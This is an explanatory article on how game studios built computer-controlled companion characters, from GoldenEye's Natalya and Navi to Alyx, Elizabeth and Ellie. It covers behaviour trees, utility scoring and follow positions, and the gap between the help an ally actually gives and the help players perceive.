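# How game studios built AI allies that players experience as helpful

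## What game allies do, and how their help is measured

Many video games give the player an ally, a computer-controlled character who fights, explores or talks alongside the player for much of the game. Studios usually want the ally to make the player more likely to succeed and to make the player feel helped, but an ally can do either without the other.

In *Left 4 Dead*, which Valve released in 2008, four survivors fight through crowds of zombies. When fewer than four people are playing, bots (computer-controlled characters) fill the empty places. *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, a set of Valve slides by Booth, lists the ways the game cheats to keep those bots trustworthy. A bot's bullets do no damage to teammates. Bots never throw Molotovs, petrol bombs that can set teammates on fire. A bot that ends up far out of place reappears near the team when no human is looking at it. Players benefit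 from these cheats but can hardly credit the bots for them, because they don't see the accidents that were prevented.

Kill Screen's *How Ellie's pathfinding made you love her* reports that players feel great affection for Ellie, the girl who accompanies the player's character in *The Last of Us* (2013), even though she just throws a bottle now and then and, very occasionally, provides a health pack. In *Exploring the Design of Companions in Video Games*, Bouquet, Mäkelä and Schmidt (2021) count her among the characters fans love, but note that the allies in her game have no clear function in play.

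### What counts as an ally

*I'm Glad You Are on My Side* (Emmerich, Ring and Masuch, 2018) defines a companion as a non-player character, human or not, who accompanies the player's character for a large part of the game and can act as a sidekick or an ally. Bouquet and colleagues use the same definition. Developers use "companion", "buddy" and "ally" more or less interchangeably. Some writers keep "ally" for a character about as capable as the player's own and call a weaker one a sidekick, but in its broad sense "ally" covers both.

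That definition depends mainly on time and allegiance. It excludes an enemy who pursues the player for the whole game, because the enemy is on the other side, and a friendly, useful shopkeeper, because he stays in the shop. A human teammate does everything an ally does but falls outside the definition because a person makes the decisions. The *Left 4 Dead* bots are a borderline case, since a human can take over a bot's place, or hand it back, during a game.

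An older definition, by the games researcher Henrik Warpefelt and colleagues, also required that the player control the companion. Bouquet and colleagues reasonably drop this condition, since it would exclude both Ellie and *BioShock Infinite*'s Elizabeth, who act entirely on their own. Players also have different degrees of control over their allies. Atreus, the hero's son in *God of War* (2018), looks after himself but shoots arrows when the player tells him to. *Final Fantasy XII* lets players write their allies' combat rules by choosing commands, conditions and priorities. An ally doesn't need a body either. Cortana, in the *Halo* series, is only a voice for long stretches.

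### How a scripted ally decides

A scripted ally follows rules that designers wrote. Designers often organise these rules as a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the game checks repeatedly, often several times a second. For example, a very small tree might first check whether the player is down and, if so, have the ally revive them. If the player is not down, the ally shoots any enemy in sight. If no enemy is in sight, it catches up with the player if they are more than ten metres away. Otherwise, it stands and looks around. The order of the checks sets the ally's priorities, so this ally always stops shooting to revive the player, even when the enemies it is fighting are the ones that downed the player.

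Behaviour trees are old enough to be taught in lectures, such as Mount and Eastman's *Artificial Intelligence for Games*, and are still used. For a student dissertation, Tan (2025) built a test game in Unreal Engine 5 in which behaviour trees control the allies, and gathered players' experiences of it.

The questions in such a tree have yes-or-no answers, which is a crude way to treat something like danger. Dill, in *Dual-Utility Reasoning*, contrasts them with utility scoring, in which the game calculates how good each option is at that moment and uses the numbers to choose. The teaching page *Utility systems* sets out the usual recipe. Designers pick the considerations that bear on each action, convert each one to a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the numbers together. The action with the highest product wins. With invented figures, an ally choosing among three actions might face this:

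| Action | First consideration | Second consideration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the nearest enemy | Threat from that enemy: 0.8 | Clear line of fire: 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Take cover | Danger to the ally: 0.4 | Nearness of cover: 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Heal the player | Player's injuries: 0.7 | Nearness of the player: 0.5 | 0.35 |

The ally shoots. If the player then takes a bad hit and the injury figure rises to 1.0, healing scores 0.50 and the ally should switch. But characters that constantly rescore their options tend to switch back and forth between two of them and finish neither, so designers commonly add a small bonus to whatever the character is already doing. A bonus of 0.05 raises shooting from 0.48 to 0.53, so the ally keeps shooting instead of healing the badly wounded player.

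Designers adjust these numbers until the choices look right, as *Utility systems* explains, and in games where a perfectly consistent character would seem robotic, they often have the game pick at random from the few highest-scoring actions. A high score therefore reflects a designer's judgement about what the ally should do, which may not match what would help most. Large commercial games have used this method for allies. *Dragon Age Inquisition's Utility Scoring Architecture*, in Game AI Pro 3, covers a game in which three allies fight beside the player.

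Games also control where an ally stands by choosing follow positions, which are spots near the player for the ally to move to. In *Left 4 Dead*, a set of behaviours called Legs keeps the bot near the team while another set picks targets and attacks. Good positions can be hard to choose. GoldFire Studios, which makes the exploration game *Arctic Awakening*, did not want players trailing after their robot ally, Alfie, so it had him try to stay in front of them. The studio's *New Companion AI* reports that Alfie had no idea where he was going and many players got completely lost in the forest. Simpson (2023) acknowledges in *Companion AI Improvements* that even after a rebuild, Alfie was often just trying to get into the player's field of view without a full model of the world around him.

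Allies also use barks, short spoken lines triggered by game events. Some carry information. Dogmeat, the dog in *Fallout 3*, growls when enemies are near, so the player can get ready. Others mostly create an impression. An ally who shouts "Flanking!" while walking round a corner seems to be carrying out a plan, even if the game has no code for planning. If the player responds with covering fire, the teamwork comes from the player.

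### Actual help and perceived help

An ally's actual help is the player's average result with the ally minus the same player's average result without it. The result might be fights won, health left or minutes taken, and an ally can improve one of these while worsening another.

Small decisions, such as which enemy to attack first, can change the outcome of a fight. Tremblay's *From Skyrim to Metal Gear Solid* gives the example of one fighter against two enemies. The fighter has 12 health and deals 2 damage with each attack. One enemy has 5 health and deals 1 damage a round, and the other has 6 health and deals 2. The fighter strikes first in each round, then every surviving enemy strikes back. If the fighter starts with the enemy that has less health, that enemy dies in the third round and the fighter dies in the fifth. If the fighter starts with the enemy that deals more damage, both enemies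 are dead by the sixth round and the fighter has 3 health left.

A player who glances at an ally will see it shooting at enemies whether or not it has chosen the best target. *Target Selection for AI Companions in FPS Games* (Tremblay, Dragert and Verbrugge, 2014) studies how allies in first-person shooters (FPS) should make that choice. The best order in which to attack enemies becomes very hard to compute as fights grow, but Tremblay and colleagues report that a simple rule, which weighs the damage an enemy deals against its health, finds the best order about half the time and usually comes within 1% of the best result.

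Perceived help is how much the player notices the ally's contribution and credits the ally with it. A player can see an ally firing and still credit the win to their own aim. Later experiments on credit and blame examined this tendency directly.

Suppose a player wins a certain fight 60% of the time alone. With ally A, who works out of sight and thins out the enemies before they arrive, the player wins 75% of the time. With ally B, who runs up and hands over a health pack in plain view, the player wins 62% of the time. Ally A's actual help is 15 percentage points, and ally B's is 2.

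Suppose the player fights a hundred times with each ally and then rates them. Without either ally's help, the player would win about 60 of those fights. With A, the player wins about 75 but sees only their own shooting in every win, so the extra 15 look like the result of skill or easy fights. With B, the player wins about 62 and remembers a health pack from most of those wins, although about 60 would have happened anyway. If the ratings follow what the player saw, B could easily get 8 out of 10 and A a 3.

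Experience will not reliably correct this. Players seldom repeat a fight with and without the ally under the same conditions, and luck hides small effects. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), detecting A's contribution would take about 150 fights with A and 150 without. Detecting B's would take more than 9,000 of each. A studio that records play from thousands of people could make this comparison, but a single player could not.

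However, the player may not have made a mistake. Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, argues that the one purpose of game AI is to let developers create a compelling experience for the player. By that standard, a studio that ships B has done its job if players enjoyed the fight more. This defence weakens once players start to rely on their ratings, because someone who believes B has been winning fights for them will take B into the hardest fight in the game, where A would have helped far more.

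### What an ally can cost

Allies also do harm, and some of it affects the result. An ally who needs rescuing takes the player away from the fight. Atreus sometimes gets caught by an enemy and calls for help, and early versions of Ellie wandered off and got grabbed so often that her developers changed her behaviour. An ally can also block a doorway, so GoldFire let the player shove Alfie aside. In a stealth game, an ally who walks in front of a guard can ruin several minutes of careful work. Enemies in *The Last of Us* ignore allies who cross their line of sight, probably to spare players that frustration, as Bouquet and colleagues suggest.

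Allies can also hurt the player's experience without changing the win rate, for example by interrupting. Gameranx reports that Obsidian Entertainment, the studio behind the role-playing game *Avowed*, did not want its companions to become backseat drivers or make players feel second-guessed, and that it made more of their conversations optional.

An ally can also help so effectively that it takes over the part the player came to play. An ally who kills every enemy raises the win rate to 100% and leaves the player with nothing to do. Before *God of War* came out, its gameplay engineering lead, Jeet Shroff, promised on PlayStation Blog that Atreus would "never steal a kill from you". BioWare, the studio behind *Dragon Age: Inquisition*, refined its friendly AI to keep players in control, according to *Designing the AI of Dragon Age* (Francis, 2017), which introduces a talk by a BioWare developer.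 Some players are also reluctant to give up control. Bouquet and colleagues cite a study in which role-playing gamers did not always trust the computer to handle their companions properly, and Tremblay describes this distrust as a general problem.

How much frustration players will accept from a bot depends on what they compare it with. Human partners block doorways too, and according to the session description for *Drop-Out Bots*, a Game Developers Conference talk archived on GDC Vault, bots must not frustrate the player more than a person in the same place would.

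### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about how allies work comes from postmortems, in which developers explain after release how they built something and what went wrong. There is no better source on the mechanisms. No player could have worked out from play alone, for example, that the *Left 4 Dead* bots teleport only when unobserved. Postmortems can also record failed attempts that were never released. In the conference talk *Ellie*, Dyckhoff, a programmer who built the character, promises to review her shortcomings, and GDC Vault advertises *Raising Atreus for Battle in 'God of War'* as covering several approaches to the boy that came before the final one.

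These accounts are much weaker evidence of whether the ally worked. Conferences and journalists seek out developers whose games succeeded. GamesBeat, for example, ran its postmortem interview with Cory Barlog, the creative director of *God of War*, after the game had won Game of the Year. An ally built on the same principles for a game that flopped may leave no record, so a technique common to famous allies could be just as common among forgotten ones. The speakers are also judging their own work, sometimes while selling it. In the same pre-release article that included Shroff's promise, Barlog said that playtesters who arrived saying they hated children finished by calling Atreus their favourite character. That may well be true, but he did not say how many testers felt this way, and no second group played without the boy.

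In these accounts, developers tend to judge an ally's success by feel. PlayStation Blog's *Worlds Collide Episode 3* describes Atreus's combat as going from "feeling mediocre" to "feeling empowering and eventful", but gives no figures for how players fared before and after. Valve ran teams of four bots through *Left 4 Dead* at accelerated speed to find faults. A similar set-up could have measured how much a fourth bot helps by comparing teams of four with teams of three, but Booth's slides give no such comparison. Readers can therefore put a good deal of trust in a developer's statement that an ally follows a certain rule, but rather less in a statement that players loved the result.

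Experiments can supply the missing comparison by giving similar players different allies, or none, and recording both their scores and their opinions. But a laboratory session may last only half an hour, often in a small game built for the experiment, while players spend many hours with Ellie or Atreus and may grow to like them or lose patience with them. Simulations like Tremblay's are further still from ordinary play. They can calculate exactly how much an ally helps in a simplified fight, but they involve no human players, so they can't show whether players would notice the help.

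Reviews and fan opinion come from people who finished the real game, in numbers no laboratory can match. They are mixed evidence of perceived help, since players' affection for a character may owe as much to the writing and the actor as to anything the character did in a fight. Secondhand accounts of how a game was made also need care. *The NPC AI of The Last of Us* (Panwar, 2022), a student case study, surveys the techniques behind that game's characters, and where such a survey agrees with the developers, it is not independent confirmation of what they said.

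## Escorts, sidekicks and squads, 1997 to 2009

Several of the best-known allies of the late 1990s made their games harder. Players had to protect them, wait for them or listen to them, and complained about it for years. Over the next decade, studios tried several ways to remove those burdens while keeping the allies.

### Allies the player must keep alive

In some missions of *GoldenEye 007*, a James Bond shooter that the British studio Rare released in 1997, the player must protect a programmer called Natalya Simonova and fails if she dies. In GamesRadar+'s *I didn't really know what I was working on*, David Doak, who worked on the missions and the enemy AI, counts the escort missions among the ideas that did not work. He jokes that players' success depended on whether Natalya would "randomly throw her head in the path of a bullet".

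Game Developer's *The AI of GoldenEye 007*, which draws on an interview with Doak, explains that the characters were not aware of one another. Rare therefore had to write special behaviour for Natalya's levels so that the guards would not all shoot at her at once and would aim at the player too. Doak's joke suggests that she was still shot often.

Suppose an escort has a one in ten chance of walking into fire and dying in each of five gunfights, whatever the player does. Her chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. She is a large net hindrance, because even a player who makes no mistakes fails about four attempts in ten.

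In Capcom's horror game *Resident Evil 4* (2005), the player rescues Ashley Graham, the US president's daughter, and then has to escort her. She has her own health, and enemies can pick her up and carry her away. If she dies or they escape with her, the game is over. The player can tell her to wait or follow, and she can hide in certain containers. But if she follows, she is in the middle of the fight, and if she waits, the player can't see who is creeping up on her. Either way, she takes attention the player needs for the enemies.

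FoAM's *Companions in games*, a set of notes for a research project on artificial companions, acknowledges that Ashley points out possible puzzle solutions but says she was poorly received. It suggests that horror is very unforgiving of silly AI behaviour, and that enemies recapture Ashley too often for players to become attached to her. These are the researchers' impressions, not survey results, but the second point fits the way the game works, because an ally who keeps disappearing has less time to win players over.

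### Sidekicks who get in the way

*Daikatana*, a shooter that John Romero's studio Ion Storm released in 2000, gave the player two armed sidekicks, Superfly Johnson and Mikiko Ebihara, who were supposed to help in fights. The game ended if either of them died, and the player could not leave a level without them. They were also bad at finding their way around, and when one got stuck, the player had to go back and fetch them rather than continue alone.

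The scientists in Valve's *Half-Life* (1998) follow the player on request, and some locked doors open only for them. *Alone Together*, a player's essay in PopMatters, recalls them as "hilariously stupid" because they would run into danger when told to. A character ordered to follow takes the shortest route to the player, even through gunfire, unless a programmer has also written rules about danger. If the scientist dies on the way, the player can no longer get the door open.

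Enemies in these games were no cleverer than allies, but their flaws bothered players less. An essay quoted by FoAM argues that nobody expects much of a monster, whereas a human character breaks the illusion by blocking the player's shots, getting confused by doorways or repeating a phrase for the tenth time. Allies also have far longer to make mistakes, since most enemies die within seconds of meeting the player.

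A squad can hide some of this. In Nintendo's *Pikmin* (2001), the player commands up to 100 small plant-like creatures, which FoAM's notes describe as much more forgiving than having a single companion. Losing one hardly matters, and players can find their failings funny because the creatures are so obviously alien. The notes also describe Floyd, a robot in *Jet Force Gemini* who has a weak gun with endless ammunition. He may not help much, but he cannot be destroyed, so the player never has to protect him.

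### The guide who interrupts

Navi, the fairy who accompanies the hero of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998), began as a marker to show which enemy the player was targeting. In Nintendo's *Where the Name Navi Came From*, the designer Yoshiaki Koizumi recalls that he didn't want a plain triangle, so he made a ball of light with wings and called it the Fairy Navigation System. After his colleague Toru Osawa shortened this to Navi, Koizumi began to think of her as a character. Her colour could show whether someone was friendly, and if she talked, she could guide the player through the story.

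Navi helped as a marker in every fight, but she became famous for shouting "Hey! Listen!" and then stating the obvious. Shigeru Miyamoto, the game's producer, was already unhappy with this in an interview for a strategy guide that Kotaku dates to April 1999. Nintendo Life's *Even Miyamoto Doesn't Like Stupid Navi in Zelda* (2022) quotes him calling her advice "the biggest weakpoint" of the game. He said that tailoring advice to each player's situation would have taken as long as developing an entire game. The team therefore deliberately kept her at a "stupid" level, repeating the same things, because he thought more sophisticated hints would make the remaining stupidity more obvious. He had wanted to remove the whole system but felt this would be even less friendly to players, some of whom might return after a month away and need reminding what to do.

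Miyamoto also noticed that different people got stuck in different places, with no consistent pattern. This makes fixed hints wasteful. If a game has ten puzzles and a different tenth of the players gets stuck on each one, showing everyone a hint at every puzzle interrupts the average player with nine unnecessary hints for each useful one.

Many readers who commented on Nintendo Life's article defended Navi, and several said she mostly waits for the player to press a button. One blamed the sound of her shout, pointing out that the fairy in the next *Zelda* game worked in much the same way but announced her hints with a tinkle. People who comment on a *Zelda* article aren't a fair sample of players, but the suggestion is plausible because players hear the shout even when they have no use for the hint.

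### Making dependence the subject

*Ico*, which Sony released in 2001, is in effect one long escort mission. A boy leads a girl called Yorda out of a castle by the hand while shadow creatures try to drag her away. She needs as much protection as Natalya, but the shadows are after her and pose little direct threat to the boy, so protecting her doesn't distract the player from another fight. She also opens magically sealed doors that the boy can't, which gives the player a practical reason to want her there.

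Yorda speaks a language that the player can't understand, so she can express alarm or curiosity without repeating advice the way Navi does. FoAM lists natural language among the quickest ways for a game character to annoy the player, and lists dependence as a good way to build a relationship.

The same notes describe an uneven attachment to her. It starts quite high, drops when the player realises that she is "actually quite annoying", partly because she can't avoid the shadows, and returns near the end, when the game takes her away. So even in a game designed around protecting someone, the protecting became tiresome, at least for this writer, though *Ico* seems to have added a reason to forgive it.

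### How playtests changed Alyx

Alyx Vance fought beside the player for parts of *Half-Life 2* (2004), and Valve made her a companion for most of *Half-Life 2: Episode One* (2006). Combine OverWiki's *Developer commentary/Half-Life 2* transcribes Valve's in-game commentary for the episode, in which the writer Erik Wolpaw says that anyone who disliked Alyx was not going to have much fun, so making her likeable was one of the most crucial goals.

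Valve first gave Alyx lines like "Hurry up!" and "Keep moving!" to create urgency, but Matt T. Wood says that players hated her after about three minutes of this. The urgency also faded if the player stood still for long enough, because Alyx ran out of lines and went into a relaxed idle animation. Valve cut the impatient lines and, for most of the game, had her follow the player instead of leading. Finding the right speed for this took many more playtests. She ended up faster than the player's normal pace but slower than the player's sprint, so she can catch up with a player who is exploring and never outruns one in a hurry.

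Early versions of Alyx gave plenty of hints. Testers preferred her to state a goal and then step aside, so Valve removed almost all the hints. Later tests showed that players did want to be able to ask her for help, so Valve restored some hints, but only for players who pressed the "use" key on her. This largely solves Miyamoto's problem, because the game no longer has to guess who is stuck. Chet Faliszek adds that Valve learned this too late in development to teach players properly that the feature existed.

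Valve also tried having Alyx operate power boxes while the player protected her. The developers expected this to be entertaining, but testers found it annoying. Alyx either ignored the fighting around her or kept interrupting the job the player was waiting for her to finish. In the released game, the player can operate the boxes. Jake Nicholson concluded that when Alyx commits to a task in the middle of the action, she has to finish it quickly.

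A more successful idea was to make the protection mutual. Robin Walker told Richardson, in *Hidden Half-Life*, that Valve wanted to reverse the usual escort by giving Alyx the only gun in a dark place, where she would need the player's flashlight to see her targets. Testers didn't like being unarmed, so Valve gave them weapons again. They mostly kept lighting up targets for her even though they no longer had to, which is better evidence that they enjoyed it than their behavior while unarmed.

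Valve sometimes reduced Alyx's help on purpose. She sits out almost every boss fight. Ido Magal explains in the commentary that too much help dilutes the player's sense of accomplishment. When the player destroys a strider, a huge three-legged war machine, she comes back to celebrate. Doug Wood describes her praise as one of Valve's main ways of rewarding players.

The commentary doesn't give the number of testers or any scores, and its audience had already bought the game. Still, it links specific complaints to specific changes and describes ideas that failed, so it is stronger evidence than a general statement that players loved Alyx.

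By *Episode Two* (2007) these lessons had become rules. In GamesRadar+'s *Half-life 2's David Speyrer*, the project's lead says that the player should set the pace and solve most of the problems, and that Alyx must not steal the fun, talk too much or be too quiet. The game has a car, so players can drive off without her. Speyrer explains in GamesRadar+'s *Opening The Orange Box* that if someone finishes a map having left her behind by accident, the game brings her forward, because having to go back would be an undue punishment. *Daikatana* had made players go back.

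### Letting players write the rules

*Final Fantasy XII* (2006) dealt with allies' bad decisions by leaving the rules to the player. Each member of the party has a list of them, called gambits. A gambit pairs a target, often with a condition attached, with an action. Whenever the character is ready to act, the game reads the list from the top and uses the first gambit that applies. Here is a short list for Penelo, one of the party:

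| Priority | Target and condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ally with less than 50% health | Cast Cure |
| 2 | The enemy the party leader is attacking | Attack |
| 3 | An ally with less than 90% health | Cast Cure |

The leader attacks a wolf while everyone is healthy. Nobody needs healing, so the game skips Penelo's first gambit and applies the second, which has her attack the wolf. The wolf then bites Basch, another party member, down to 40% health. On Penelo's next turn the first gambit applies, and she heals him to 80%. He is now above the first gambit's 50% threshold, so she goes back to attacking. When the wolf dies, the second gambit has no target, so the game moves to the third, and Penelo heals Basch again because he is below 90%.

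If the player swaps the top two gambits, Penelo keeps attacking as long as the leader has a target, even if Basch is about to die. A designer can make the same mistake in a behaviour tree, but here the player can see the list and correct the mistake before the next fight. They can also override the list with a direct command at any time.

Gambits require the player to do some of the designer's work, which not everyone wants to do. Good enough lists also let the party win ordinary fights while the player does little more than walk between them. Some players enjoyed watching their plan work, but others complained that the game was playing itself.

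### Bots in seats meant for people

*Left 4 Dead* (2008) needed allies that could take over from a human player mid-game. According to Booth, bots let Valve always balance the difficulty for a team of four, and let a player take a break without ruining the session for the other three.

A substitute can spoil a game by being too good as well as by being useless. Booth's slides therefore describe bots with simulated senses, simulated aim and human-like reaction times, so that players will accept them as fair. The bots' decisions are meant to be reliable and predictable, and they put human teammates ahead of other bots. When a bot is trying to help a player who has been knocked down, it can work out which of two enemies is the greater threat to that player, not just to itself.

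Booth describes rescuing fallen human players as a difficult issue. A bot that runs straight to the player may go down too. Clearing the area first may be the better choice, but to the player on the ground it looks as if the bot is ignoring them.

Valve teleports stray bots back to the team when nobody is watching, because losing a bot would penalize its teammates for a mistake they didn't make. *Replayable Cooperative Game Design* (Booth, 2009) rejects doing the same to human stragglers because players rebel against heavy-handed enforcement, so people who wander off have to face the zombies alone.

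Rescue was unpopular in escort missions but popular here, and the same slides give a possible reason. Some of the infected can pin a survivor down completely, so a teammate has to step in. Booth observes that players really enjoy this because helping is easy, the benefits usually outweigh the drawbacks, and the rescuer knows that they will probably need rescuing soon themselves. Natalya's missions lacked these conditions. However, Booth was describing people helping people, and players may not feel the same about helping a bot. Researchers later used this game to study that question in the laboratory.

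### What designers believed by 2009

Designers had also come to believe that good behaviour was hardly worth building unless the player could see it. Martin Hollis, who directed *GoldenEye*, said in a 2004 talk quoted by Game Developer, "There's no point having sophisticated AI that the player doesn't notice."

The best-known evidence came from Bungie, the studio behind the shooter *Halo* (2001), and it was mostly about enemies. The speakers' notes for *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a talk at the 2002 Game Developers Conference, promise advice on making a game's enemies appear intelligent and cheerfully admit that the speakers don't know how to make them actually intelligent. Butcher and Griesemer, in *The Illusion of Intelligence*, compared two playtests:

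| Testers' opinion | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Enemies somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Enemies not intelligent | 20% | 0% |
| Game too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Difficulty about right | 52% | 92% |

Their slides summarize this as "Tougher = Smarter" and list it alongside the enemies' lifespan. An enemy that survives longer has time to dodge, take cover and throw a grenade where the player can see it.

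Bungie usually tested with 25 to 35 people, so the rise from 8% to 43% is probably a change from two or three people to about a dozen. Chance would rarely produce a rise that large. But the tougher version's difficulty also suited the testers far better, and people who are enjoying a game more may rate everything in it more highly. The slides also don't rule out other changes between the two versions.

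It is also unclear how far the result applies to allies. A tougher ally would have more time to look clever, but it would also win more of the player's fights, which Valve had taken care to prevent. *Halo* had a squad of allied marines, and in *Jaime Griesemer talks to CVG* (2002) the interviewer says how impressive they were. Griesemer replies that the AI in *Halo* was only concerned with shooting and not being shot.

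In the *Episode One* commentary, transcribed by Combine OverWiki, Robin Walker says that "character AI is all about putting on a good show." His example is Alyx, whose most common move in a fight late in production was to run backwards while shooting. This was realistic but dull to watch, so Valve added crouching and aiming. Walker says the change made no functional difference to how well she fought but made her much more fun to watch.

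Designers disagreed on how much an ally could cheat. Butcher and Griesemer wanted characters with "real" perception and no cheating, so that players could surprise and fool them. Booth also limited his bots' senses, but let them cheat when playing fair would hurt the team.

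## Elizabeth and Ellie: allies built around what the player sees, 2013

In 2013 two studios released games whose stories depend on the player caring about one ally. Irrational Games' *BioShock Infinite* is a first-person shooter set in a flying city in 1912. The player's character, Booker DeWitt, has to retrieve a young woman named Elizabeth, who then accompanies him for most of the game. In Naughty Dog's *The Last of Us*, a hardened survivor named Joel takes fourteen-year-old Ellie across an America ruined by a fungal infection. A programmer from each team explained the ally's behaviour at the 2014 Game Developers Conference, and both had built it around what the player would see.

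Both allies took shape late in development. John Abercrombie led the team working on Elizabeth for the project's final eight months, according to the speaker biographies in AAAI's *Invited Talks*, from a conference on AI in games. AI and Games' *Endure and Survive* (2020) reports that Naughty Dog threw out the previous version of Ellie's behaviour system and developed the final one in the last five months before release.

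### Keeping Elizabeth in view

Ken Levine, who directed *BioShock Infinite*, wanted to avoid another escort mission. In The Georgia Straight's *Ken Levine takes BioShock from the sea to the sky with Infinite*, he promises that Elizabeth is not "somebody that you have to protect". Levine also told Time (2011) that the first *BioShock* would have used signs to show players that a level had two areas to explore, whereas Elizabeth could mention them. He didn't want her to remind players of the paperclip in Microsoft Office, an animated helper notorious for unsolicited advice. A remark can carry the same information as a sign, so this change could make players feel more helped without giving them more help.

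Elizabeth could only work as an ally if players were aware of her, but Irrational's first version of her walked behind them, out of sight in a first-person game. In Edge Online's *BioShock Infinite's AI lead on Elizabeth's difficult and frustrating birth* (2014), Abercrombie calls the result "disastrous" because players had to turn round for any interaction with her.

The team then tried to predict a spot in the player's field of view and send her there. This made her move unnaturally, probably because the spot moves so quickly when the player turns. If the game always sends Elizabeth to a point five metres straight ahead of the player, and the player turns 90 degrees to look in a shop window, that point moves about seven metres. The turn may take a quarter of a second, so Elizabeth must either fall out of view or sprint across the street for no reason the player can see.

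The solution took its name from soccer, where a defender tries to stay "goal side", between the attacker and the goal. The programmers tried to keep Elizabeth between Booker and his destination, according to GamesBeat's *How soccer and theater helped Irrational create BioShock Infinite's Elizabeth* (2014). They put fixed target positions in the level, and the game chose among them using the player's location and movement. In the example from The Escapist's *BioShock Infinite's Elizabeth Uses Theater Technique for AI*, the target is a turnstile, and Elizabeth can be anywhere along the path from the player to it.

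The turnstile stays in the same place when the player looks in the shop window, so Elizabeth can keep strolling towards it. She needs a new route only when the player walks off in another direction.

This relies on designers knowing where players want to go, which they usually do in a level with one way forward. Alfie, the robot in *Arctic Awakening*, had no such destination to lead players to. Even in Columbia, *BioShock Infinite*'s flying city, the system could not predict everything players did. Abercrombie gave the example of a player who leaps over a railing to take a shortcut, leaving the ally to find another way down.

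Irrational also wrote some scenes where the player has to catch up with Elizabeth, reversing the usual order. *By Your Side* (Wallace, 2014) describes one in which she is already dancing on a dock when the player arrives, and she asks Booker to dance.

### Giving her something to do

Once Elizabeth was in front, players could see everything she did, and could also see when she was idle. In *Bringing BioShock Infinite's Elizabeth to Life*, Abercrombie (2014) writes that she had to be both "the entertainer and the entertained". She needed interests of her own, but scripting every moment by hand would have taken too much work.

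The team therefore put "look-at markers" on objects all over the city. Each marker had settings for how interesting the object was, how long Elizabeth should look at it and how near she had to be. Level designers placed some of the markers, and the game generated others during play. Timers and cool-downs kept her from staring. For example, she might look at a painting for four seconds because it was the most interesting thing in the room. It would still be the most interesting thing when the four seconds ended, so she would look at it again unless a cool-down stopped her. A two-minute cool-down would make her ignore the painting and turn to the next most interesting object.

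For physical actions, Irrational used what it called smart terrain, which attaches the interaction to the object. A bench, for example, can specify that a character may sit there, where to stand, and which animation to play. A designer can then add benches to a new street without rewriting Elizabeth's code. Her code still became so complicated that, according to Edge Online, the programmers named her character class "WTFLIZ".

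All of this was wasted if the player was looking the other way, so the game favoured objects in the player's view. Elizabeth drew attention to the rest with sounds. She might sigh as she sat down on a couch, say "hmm" or announce that she had found an item. The sighs gave players a reason to turn round, and the announcements also helped them find items they might otherwise have missed.

Before release, Irrational told GameSpot that Elizabeth had to pick the right moment because the studio couldn't ask the player to be an improvisation partner. Kotaku Australia quotes a developer on what her AI had to check first: "Is he looking? Is he shooting? Is he paying attention?" Navi, the fairy in *Ocarina of Time*, had shouted for attention without such checks.

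Elizabeth's habits of leaning on walls and eating cotton candy don't help the player win fights, but they may make her seem more helpful, because a player who thinks of her as a person can feel grateful to her when supplies arrive. In *Elizabeth and Samantha*, Pike calls her arguably the first game companion who "has felt real", and contrasts her with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which responded to his attempts at conversation with web searches. Pike is only one player, but he reacted as Irrational hoped players would.

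### Out of sight in a fight

Irrational at first tried to keep Elizabeth on screen during combat too, but she chose poor places to stand when trying to avoid the line of fire, and she distracted the player from the enemies. The team then realised that players in a firefight didn't notice whether she was on screen, so the game could put her somewhere out of the way. If the player kept looking at her, the game brought her close and had her find cover. When a pathfinding failure sent her running through gunfire, she threw up her arms and covered her head, which made the mistake look like fear.

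Because Elizabeth hides, the team had her contribute by throwing supplies to the player. GameSpot's interview described a plan in which she could search the area for ammunition or toss some over when the player was running low. In the released game, she also throws health kits and the "salts" that power Booker's special abilities. She calls out that she has something, and the player presses a button to catch it.

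Walls and furniture often blocked Elizabeth's throws to the player. Because she was off screen, the game could move her without the player seeing it. The Escapist reports that the team had the game teleport her to a place where she could make the throw. A player who hears her call and turns round sees her holding a health kit, with nothing between them.

This is staged help, meaning help whose timing, visibility or mechanism the game arranges for the player's benefit, without following the rules that bind the player. Booker, for example, can't teleport to collect ammunition. The health Elizabeth provides is still real, and it is more valuable because of its timing. A kit that restores 50 points of health gives all 50 to a player who has 20 out of 100 left, but only 10 to a player who has 90. Players know the help came from Elizabeth because they see her throw the kit. If the game instead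 quietly placed a kit on the floor whenever they were badly hurt, they would get the same health but would probably credit luck or their own searching.

Elizabeth also warned the player of certain enemies in combat. Because it is hard to give directions that make sense in the middle of a firefight, the game lit those enemies with a kind of theatrical spotlight. Her voice made it clear that she had noticed them.

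Edge Online, Wallace, The Escapist and GamesBeat all reported the same talk, so their agreement doesn't show that the techniques worked on players. Abercrombie told the audience he believed the team had made the player feel "more like a participant in the world", an opinion he reached after watching many versions fail.

### Keeping Ellie close

The camera in *The Last of Us* sits behind Joel's shoulder, so an ally beside him is often on screen anyway. Naughty Dog worried mainly that Ellie would ruin the player's plans, since players spend much of the game creeping past enemies. Kill Screen quotes Max Dyckhoff, who programmed Ellie, on the constraint the story imposed: "you can never hate Ellie".

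In an early version, Ellie wandered off and got grabbed by enemies. Players had to stop what they were doing to save her, and the constant rescues made her seem helpless, which the writers did not intend. Dyckhoff describes the general aim as keeping the character's behaviour consistent with how the story portrays her. The team made her stay nearby, reduced how often enemies grabbed her and let her stab them in the back. Dyckhoff called the stabbing "the most rewarding gameplay we have".

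An ally who stays close to the player runs into fewer enemies on her own, and the player is less likely to forget about her. Some of Ellie's lines, such as swearing under her breath as a monster passes, play only when Joel is within a metre of her. Panwar adds that if a guard notices the pair while they are close together, players can blame themselves, because they were too exposed as well, but if Ellie is ten metres away, they will blame her.

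Naughty Dog could rebuild Ellie so late partly because it didn't have to rebuild all the code she relied on. AI and Games explains that the game's characters run on finite state machines, in which a character stays in one state, such as searching or hiding, until an event moves it to another. Naughty Dog called these high-level states skills. Each skill contains a smaller state machine made of concrete actions, called behaviours, such as walking to a place or taking cover. Different characters share the behaviours. A programmer can therefore replace the logic that decides where Ellie should go and keep the code that gets her there.

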